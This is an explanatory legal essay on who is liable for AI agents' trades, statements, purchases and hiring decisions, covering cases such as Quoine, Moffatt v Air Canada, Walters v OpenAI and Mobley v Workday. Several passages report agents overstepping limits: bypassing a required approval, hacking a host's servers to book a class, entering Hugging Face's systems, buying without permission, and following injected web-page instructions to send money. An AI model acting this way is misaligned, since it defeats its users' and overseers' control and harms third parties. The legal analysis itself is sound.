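The leading case on mistakes by trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's highest court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. After Quoine failed to update some security credentials, its systems lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's program then sold ether at ten bitcoin per unit, about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program had no market data. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

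Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs made the deal. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. The programmer had not known that buyers would be trading by mistake, so B2C2 won.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have recognised an obvious error. He did not think "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night" should bind anyone in that case.

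The majority's test makes sense for a deterministic program, which always responds to the same input in the same way, so its programmer can work out in advance what it will do. The test makes much less sense for an AI agent, because the developer that trained the model knew nothing about the trade and the deployer may have given the agent only a general instruction to buy cheaply.

Suppose an AI agent orders laptops that a shop has listed at $15 instead of $1,500, and notes in its log that the price is probably an error. A human buyer who thought the same could not hold the shop to that price. Under the majority's test, the deployer might be able to, because no human knew about the error. If a human employee had placed the order, the employee's thought would count as the company's knowledge. A court could treat the agent's log the same way, although a model's written reasoning does not always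 reflect how it reached a decision.

Lord Mance's test suits AI agents better because it does not depend on anyone's thoughts. But it makes trading less predictable, since either side could later ask a judge to decide what a reasonable trader would have noticed. American courts are already closer to his position, since they can generally cancel a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party had accepted that risk.

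IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, leaves open whether *Quoine* applies to non-deterministic systems. It records the views of more than 20 people, most of them lawyers and academics, with some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group worried that if the test was the programmer's intention, companies could disclaim anything they had not expected. Most members still thought existing law could deal with many cases. The group considered agency law only briefly before concentrating on contract and negligence.

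The group thought that if an AI agent follows its instructions, a court can "look through" it to the person who gave them. This is harder when the agent doesn't follow its instructions. One member described an agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a software fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the requirement and released the fix.

The group also worked through a hypothetical similar to the Australian fitness-class incident. Alice tells her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight, and to ask before doing anything drastic. Her card details are in an online document, but the service that hosts it is down. The agent breaks into the hosting company's servers, which disrupts the company's business and exposes other customers' data. The agent writes in its log that it would normally have consulted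 Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

IMDA's group could not agree on who should pay. The supplier's terms made Alice responsible for everything the agent did, but the host and its customers had never accepted those terms. Everyone involved might also have taken reasonable care. Some members favoured strict liability, possibly limited to high-risk uses or capped at a fixed sum. Others feared it would make users careless and discourage companies from offering AI agents.

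Contracts can prevent some of these disputes. The paper gives the example of a company whose staff review its AI agent's purchases weekly, and which negotiates a right to cancel any purchase within a week. This protects a buyer that can persuade its suppliers to agree. The group also noted that a powerful company could use such a clause to cancel any deal its agent made, while consumers would have to accept the risk.

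### The airline's chatbot

A company can also be liable for what its system tells people, even if the system has no authority to make contracts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot wrote that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied in time and was refused.

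Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

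Even after that finding, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation to hold the airline liable. This meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Rivers found a duty of care, even though the loss was purely financial, because Moffatt was a customer. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

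The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It submitted no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it was relying on. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly or displayed a clear warning would have a better defence of its own conduct, but blaming the chatbot would still not help.

### False statements about other people

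Defamation law protects the people a false statement is about, rather than those who relied on it, as Moffatt did. In the US, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at least negligent, and that the statement damaged the claimant's reputation. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

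The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation, and ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the court ruled against him without a trial, for three separate reasons.

First, ChatGPT had not made a statement of fact in the legal sense. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, Georgia law requires words that a reader could reasonably understand "as describing actual facts". Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen warnings about it, and found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

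Second, Walters had not proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this standard would amount to strict liability. Walters was also a public figure. He did not challenge the evidence of OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Third, he admitted he had suffered no loss.

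Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks *Walters v OpenAI* was too weak a case to show much about how stronger ones would fare. Goldman points out that hardly anyone could win a claim if general warnings were enough to defeat it, and that OpenAI is dominant enough to largely set the industry standard that courts would judge it by. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. The same claim might well fail in England too, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation.

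A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled the other way in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summary described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

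The court held on 28 May 2026 that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they had their own wording and structure and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could also have checked the summaries against those pages. It had argued that it was only displaying other people's information, which search engines in Germany generally have to act on only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court's theory of liability was unusual, even though the falsehood was ordinary.

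The judges also reasoned that requiring Google to remove only obvious violations would leave nobody liable for the other violations, because the publisher could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the accusations. Nor could Google defend itself by saying that readers could have followed the links, since a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it.

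The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the claimants wanted different things. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault. The publisher and its subsidiary wanted an order to stop the statements, which a German court can grant without finding fault. Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. If the publisher had asked for damages, it would normally have had to prove at least negligence. The courts also considered different readers, since the Munich case involved an ordinary search engine user and the Georgia case involved a journalist who already distrusted ChatGPT.

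The Munich order is provisional, and Google was preparing to appeal it, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, because users understand that the content comes from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes this as the more realistic view. But the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the court did not decide whether a company can sue over harm to its reputation.

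The victim of an AI agent that publishes its own writing has a stronger claim than Walters had. In February 2026, an agent attacked a software maintainer in a post on a public blog, where readers had not necessarily seen any warning. If the post contained false statements of fact, the maintainer could argue that the agent's user was negligent in not reading the post before letting the agent publish it.

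### Does section 230 protect text that a company's system writes?

American internet companies have a defence that Google lacked in Munich. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a defamatory review on a website, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website.

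The Section 230 defence applies only if someone else provided the information. The statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as its provider, and a company whose system composes a sentence seems to qualify. The company could argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. That argument is weak when the system invents an accusation that appears in none of its sources, as it did with Walters. The Georgia court did not rely on Section 230 when it ruled against him.

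Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Lower courts have ruled differently depending on the situation, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court indicated that using AI to improve or rewrite advertisements might not be protected. These rulings are compatible because deciding whether to remove a post does not change what its author wrote.

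Lawyers disagree about how far courts will apply section 230 to generative AI. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would extend it as far as they could. In the Senate, Ted Cruz blocked Josh Hawley's bill to exclude AI-generated content from section 230. By July 2026, however, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the defence to generative AI at the start of a case.

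Section 230 should matter even less for what AI agents do than for what they write. A seller who demands payment for $14,000 worth of chairs is enforcing a contract, not treating the buyer as a publisher. If an AI agent forwards a stranger's defamatory review word for word, Section 230 may well protect its deployer, but probably not if the agent writes the review itself.

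## How far does consumer protection law reach?

To recover money from Air Canada, Jake Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless about what its chatbot told customers. A US consumer protection agency would not have to prove carelessness in a similar case. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it against most companies that deal with the public.

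### Deception and unfairness

A company acts deceptively if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a point that matters to them. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), written before Ferguson became FTC chair, takes this test from earlier court decisions. The FTC does not have to find a customer who believed the claim, and it generally does not have to prove what the company knew or intended.

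Fraud law is much harder to apply to AI agents than consumer protection law is. A customer who sues for fraud usually has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the customer to rely on it. If a retailer's AI agent promises refunds that the retailer does not give, nobody at the company may have known about the promise, and the agent has no state of mind that a court recognises. The FTC needs to show only that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decision to buy.

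A practice can be unfair without a misleading statement. The FTC has to show that the practice has caused substantial injury to consumers, or probably will, and that they can't reasonably avoid it. The practice is not unfair if its benefits to consumers or to competition outweigh the injury. The FTC explained these conditions in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress later wrote them into the Act.

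A shopping agent might add $4 express delivery to three million orders without any customer asking for it. Few customers would sue over $4, but under the FTC's statement a small harm to many people counts as substantial, and the total here is $12 million. A significant risk of concrete harm can also be enough, so the agency can act before the losses occur. Most cases involve money, health or safety, and emotional distress rarely counts as substantial harm.

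Customers could reasonably avoid the charge if the agent displayed it clearly and waited for approval, but not if it paid without asking. The developer's best argument would be that people use the agent because it doesn't keep asking questions. The FTC would have to weigh that benefit and the drawbacks of any remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate. This balancing resembles the risk–utility test for defective products, except that purely financial losses count in full.

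The closest precedent is *FTC v. Amazon*. Amazon let children buy virtual items inside games and charged their parents, often without asking for a password. In 2016 a federal judge held that charging the parents without their informed consent was unfair, and Amazon later offered refunds on more than $70 million of purchases. A parent who hands over a tablet has not agreed to every purchase a child can make on it, and the same could be true of someone who gives an AI agent a card number.

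### The FTC's position since Rytr

The FTC has been less consistent about companies whose customers misuse AI. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving users the means to deceive consumers. One of Rytr's tools wrote product reviews from a few keywords and often invented details. Rytr settled, and the FTC banned it for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

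Ferguson dissented because the complaint did not identify any published false reviews. The tool could also help an honest customer write a first draft. If a possible illegal use were enough, Ferguson argued, the makers of pencils and word processors would be breaking the law too. In Ferguson's view, a company that sells a tool with lawful uses should be liable for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive.

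The FTC adopted Ferguson's view in December 2025, after the White House had told it to review orders that burdened AI innovation. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the complaint had not alleged any violation, because it had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers, let alone substantially, or that the tool's harm would outweigh its benefits.

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson criticised language that makes AI agents sound human, because it can shield companies from the consequences of their own decisions. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the administration's clearest statement so far on liability for autonomous agents, and concludes that companies will need detailed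 logs showing who authorised a task and within what limits.

Ferguson's two positions can be reconciled because both treat AI as a tool and hold the person using it responsible. OpenAI was using its own agents when they entered Hugging Face's systems, so it could not blame a customer. But if a customer tells an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, Ferguson's remark suggests that the customer is responsible, and his Rytr dissent would protect the developer unless it had reason to expect a break-in. Neither position directly addresses a tool that does something nobody told it to do.

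An older case, *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), could help the FTC here. Neovi ran a website that created and delivered checks for users without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' money. A federal appeals court held the company liable for an unfair practice because the injury was a predictable consequence of how the service worked. Rytr only produced text that a user then had to publish. An AI agent that places orders or logs in to accounts is more like Neovi's service, because it carries out the harmful step itself.

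### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 30 September a senior official described it as an industry-wide investigation, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had examined the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 agents carried it out, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

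On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

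On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the latest known step in its investigation. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also sent demands to people at other AI companies, whom it did not name. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change the design of its models. The FTC had not announced charges against any of the companies by early December.

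The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. If a company told customers it tested dangerous models in isolation, and its own records showed the isolation kept failing, the FTC would not need to prove that anyone meant to lie. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House around the end of September, because breaking a public promise can be deceptive.

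Unfairness would be harder to prove. The FTC has a precedent for treating poor security as unfair in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which hackers stole the payment details of more than 600,000 hotel guests. But those guests had given Wyndham their information. OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems, and the FTC would have to identify consumers whom the intrusion injured or was likely to injure. Hugging Face's spending on specialists and rebuilt machines would not obviously count as consumer injury.

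### What the states' lawsuits could decide

Every state has a consumer protection statute. Many resemble section 5, and most also let consumers sue, sometimes for double or triple damages. The details vary widely. Colorado requires knowledge or recklessness for many violations, which raises part of the same difficulty as fraud. Massachusetts lets businesses sue each other for unfair practices, but its courts usually expect them to have had commercial dealings, and Hugging Face had not hired OpenAI.

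On 14 October 2026, the same day as the FTC's subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Their central allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

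A ruling for the states could matter to developers of AI agents because it would show how specific a safety claim must be for a company to be liable for it. Courts usually ignore vague boasts. "Our AI is safe" might be such a boast, but "our agent will ask you before it pays" is a factual claim that a court can check. OpenAI's Operator, which bought eggs for a journalist without permission, had such a safeguard. If a developer advertises a safeguard like this and it often fails, the states' theory would apply almost unchanged.

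The suits are unlikely to establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. They concern a chatbot's conversations with its own users, so the courts do not need to decide whether a developer is liable when an agent makes an unwanted purchase or breaks into another company's systems. Each state's courts will also apply their own state's statute, and OpenAI could settle before any court rules.

### When a consumer's own agent spends too much

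Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than expected. Suppose the traveller had set a limit of $300 and the agent spent $900. The law of authority and contract determines whether the hotel can keep the money, but the bank's duty to refund the traveller depends on federal payment rules, which Congress wrote to deal with stolen cards and relatives who spend dishonestly.

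The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E are the main rules for debit cards and bank transfers. They often limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss. The limit can rise to $500 after that, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. But a transfer is unauthorised only if another person made it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. In an example from the official commentary, a customer lends a card to a relative, who spends more than the customer allowed. The customer bears the whole loss unless they had already told the bank that the relative could no longer use the card.

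The traveller is in much the same position. They gave the agent their card details, it exceeded its instructions, and they got a hotel room. Arguing that the comparison fails because an AI agent is not a person would probably weaken the traveller's case, since a payment that no other person made looks like one the traveller made with a tool.

Credit cards do not offer much better protection against this kind of mistake. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person using the card had apparent authority. The hotel could argue that a customer who lets an agent book rooms and enter card details has given it that authority. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not what the seller promised, but this does not help if the hotel provides the room the agent booked.

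A customer has a stronger claim if a criminal hides instructions in a web page that make the agent send money to the criminal's account. The customer gets nothing in return. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has taken the position that customers who are tricked into revealing their login details have not "furnished" them to the thief, so the thief's transfers are unauthorised. A bank could reply that the customer's own agent made this transfer. There is no settled rule on which view is right.

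Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which British law still largely follows, a bank must refund a payment the customer did not consent to. The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough. These rules help a customer whose AI agent ignored a spending limit, if the limit was part of the consent given to the bank. An instruction that only the agent saw may not be part of that consent. The customer can also lose the refund through gross negligence, and banks may argue that giving passwords to an AI agent counts.

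### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would give consumers a right to choose an AI agent and use it on large online platforms. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that these are platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. The agents' providers would first have to register with the FTC.

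The bill would impose duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records, and get the user's express consent before passing its authority to another agent. Terms of service could not waive these requirements, which would address the concern of Cheong and colleagues that companies will call their systems "agents" and then disclaim an agent's duties.

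Software cannot owe duties under existing law, so the obligation that matters is the provider's weaker one, which would be to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. If a well-tested agent still booked the $900 room, the provider could argue that it had done what the bill required. Certification by a recognised body would also create a presumption of compliance, which the other side would have to rebut.

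Goodman doubts that anyone can yet build agents that meet the standard. Shoppers care about price, quality, status and ethics, and an agent often has to guess how they would balance these. If it picks a more expensive product from a company that pays its developer, it may be hard to tell whether the agent misjudged the shopper's taste or was disloyal. The required records would help less than they should, because an agent's explanation of its own reasoning is unreliable.

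The bill does not settle when an agent's deal binds its user or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out. The June draft only directed the FTC to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. The bill might also do little for a product like Perplexity's shopping agent, which a court provisionally blocked from customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon would have to admit registered agents, but through a separate interface, and the bill does not cover agents that control a browser and act as if they were the user. The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

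### Who gets paid?

Consumers cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act. Courts have long held that only the FTC can enforce it, so a person whose AI agent wasted $600 has to rely on state law, a contract or the payment rules.

The FTC itself has trouble recovering money. For decades it asked federal courts to order refunds under a provision that mentions only injunctions. A lower court used that provision to order a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held unanimously that it does not authorise such awards. The FTC relied on the same provision in the Amazon case over children's purchases, so it could not win refunds that way today.

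The FTC can still seek compensation if a company broke a specific FTC rule. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The second step removes much of the advantage of not having to prove intent. A developer whose agent overcharged customers through an unexpected fault may have violated section 5, but the fault would be hard to call dishonest.

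Civil penalties are mostly for repeat offenders. A company that violates a final FTC order can owe up to $10,000 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts separately, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum to more than $50,000. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks a rule. The money goes to the Treasury, not to the victims. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has much stronger powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate consumers.

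Section 5 can protect some bystanders. In *Neovi*, fraudsters used the accounts of people who had never dealt with the company. But the FTC looks for practices that affect many consumers, so it is unlikely to bring a case over one person who lost a place in a fitness class. Businesses get even less protection. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but a technology company with its own security team fits that category less naturally.

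Enforcement also depends on whether the commissioners want to bring a case. Goodman expects the FTC to be more political after *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. The outcome of the Rytr case had already changed with the FTC's membership. The FTC approved the order 3–2 in 2024, then voted 2–0 to set it aside a year later on the same complaint.

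## How far does anti-discrimination law reach?

Anti-discrimination law, unlike section 5 of the FTC Act, lets people who lose a job or a home to discrimination sue themselves, and in some cases they do not have to prove that it was intentional.

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age, and the claimant must prove a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever the motive. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives the example of an employer that requires a high school diploma, which may exclude more people from some groups than from others. The Supreme Court accepted a disparate impact claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the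 Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

Disparate treatment covers some automated decisions. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. If the accusation was right, someone at the company chose those ages. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle in 2023.

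When an AI agent learns its preferences from past hiring, there may be no one who intended to discriminate. The employer asked only for good candidates, the developer never saw the applications, and the software has no motive that a court recognises. The agent can still infer an applicant's age from a graduation year, or their race from the college they attended. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of motive because the claimant compares results across groups.

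### From unequal results to liability

Suppose a company's AI agent screens applicants for a call centre and advances 50% of the men and 30% of the women to an interview. (These figures and the ones that follow are invented.) A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning:

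30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

The result is well below the warning line, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the law. If ten men and ten women applied, the agent advanced five men and three women, and chance alone would produce a gap in selection rates at least that large about two times in three. If 200 men and 200 women applied, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times.

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that the agent is fair, either. If the agent advanced 98% of the men and 90% of the women, the ratio would be 0.92, but the agent would reject women five times as often as men. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well as the ratio.

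The claimant has to show a significant difference, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the difference. An AI agent may weigh hundreds of details in ways nobody can separate, but Title VII lets a claimant challenge a whole decision-making process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. That option may not be available if the records here show that the agent marks applicants down for gaps in their employment, which women have more often.

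The company must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might show that people with gaps tend to leave call-centre jobs sooner. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that this step could be too easy for employers who use machine learning, because the model is built to find whatever predicts success at work. The prediction can also be circular. If past managers gave unfairly low ratings to women who had taken time off, a model trained on those ratings will predict them accurately.

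Even if the company proves necessity, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the company's needs but that the company refuses to adopt. Suppose tests show that when the agent ignores employment gaps, new staff stay just as long and 45% of women advance, which raises the ratio to 0.9. A company that insisted on the old version would probably lose. Developers can find such alternatives fairly cheaply by running the same applications through several versions of a system, but an applicant would need a court order for access to the system and the data.

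Employers can also be liable for how they correct a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. A company is therefore safer removing a bad criterion before it deploys an AI agent than adjusting the results by race or sex afterwards.

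A claimant who wins may not receive much. In a disparate impact case under Title VII, a court can award back pay and order a change to the practice, but it cannot award punitive damages or compensation for distress.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Another job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

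Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that the federal laws on job discrimination did not apply to it because it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), because the laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the traditional employer's task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to consider further.

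The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, the company. Lin did not decide that software can be a legal agent. She wrote that the law does not distinguish between delegating a task to "an automated agent" and delegating it to a human, but her point was that a company should not escape liability by using a program to screen applicants if it would be liable for screening them by hand.

She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The employers have no discriminatory motive, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor is treated as the employers' agent, it could be held liable.

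Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. A company that sells an AI recruiting agent that searches for candidates, questions them and rejects most of them has taken over more of the employer's job than Workday allegedly did. A developer whose general-purpose model an employer has adapted for recruiting could argue that it is closer to the spreadsheet's maker, though the model, unlike a spreadsheet, evaluates applicants.

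The order also shows why disparate impact matters. Lin allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Even if Workday had known that they did, that would not have been enough to show intent.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday on or after 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. They are covered only if the employer received that result or Workday's system rejected them automatically. Workday said that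 employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep the applicants uninformed.

At this stage, Mobley needed only to make substantial allegations that the applicants had faced the same practice, and the immediate result was that they would be notified of the case. The applicants did not have to show they were qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could matter later if they ask for damages.

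In June 2026 Lin let further claims proceed, including one that alleges the software screens out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in their work history. She also ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Many AI developers are based in California, so that ruling could matter well beyond this case. Workday denies all the claims and says its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

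More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group's members. Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. A hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates.

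Workday's best evidence may be that the plaintiffs described the same silence or rejection from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference of discrimination from the number of rejections alone, an inference that helped Mobley in 2024. It does not show that the features are neutral, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected anyway. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employers before and after the features were switched on. The plaintiffs may struggle to run this test because Workday says the data it handed over do not include ages. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating ages from graduation years.

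The age claim also has legal weaknesses that a race claim would not. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older people by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot win by pointing to a better alternative. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring age claims based on disparate impact. Lin disagrees, but a higher court might agree with them.

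### The federal government's retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It tells federal agencies to give such cases a low priority, according to Compliance Alliance's *Summary of Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy Executive Order* (2025). The administration objects in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that this liability pushes companies to balance their results by race, which it says violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. *Ricci* shows that the concern about balancing is real, but an employer that drops an unnecessary criterion, as in the call-centre example, has not treated anyone differently because of race or sex.

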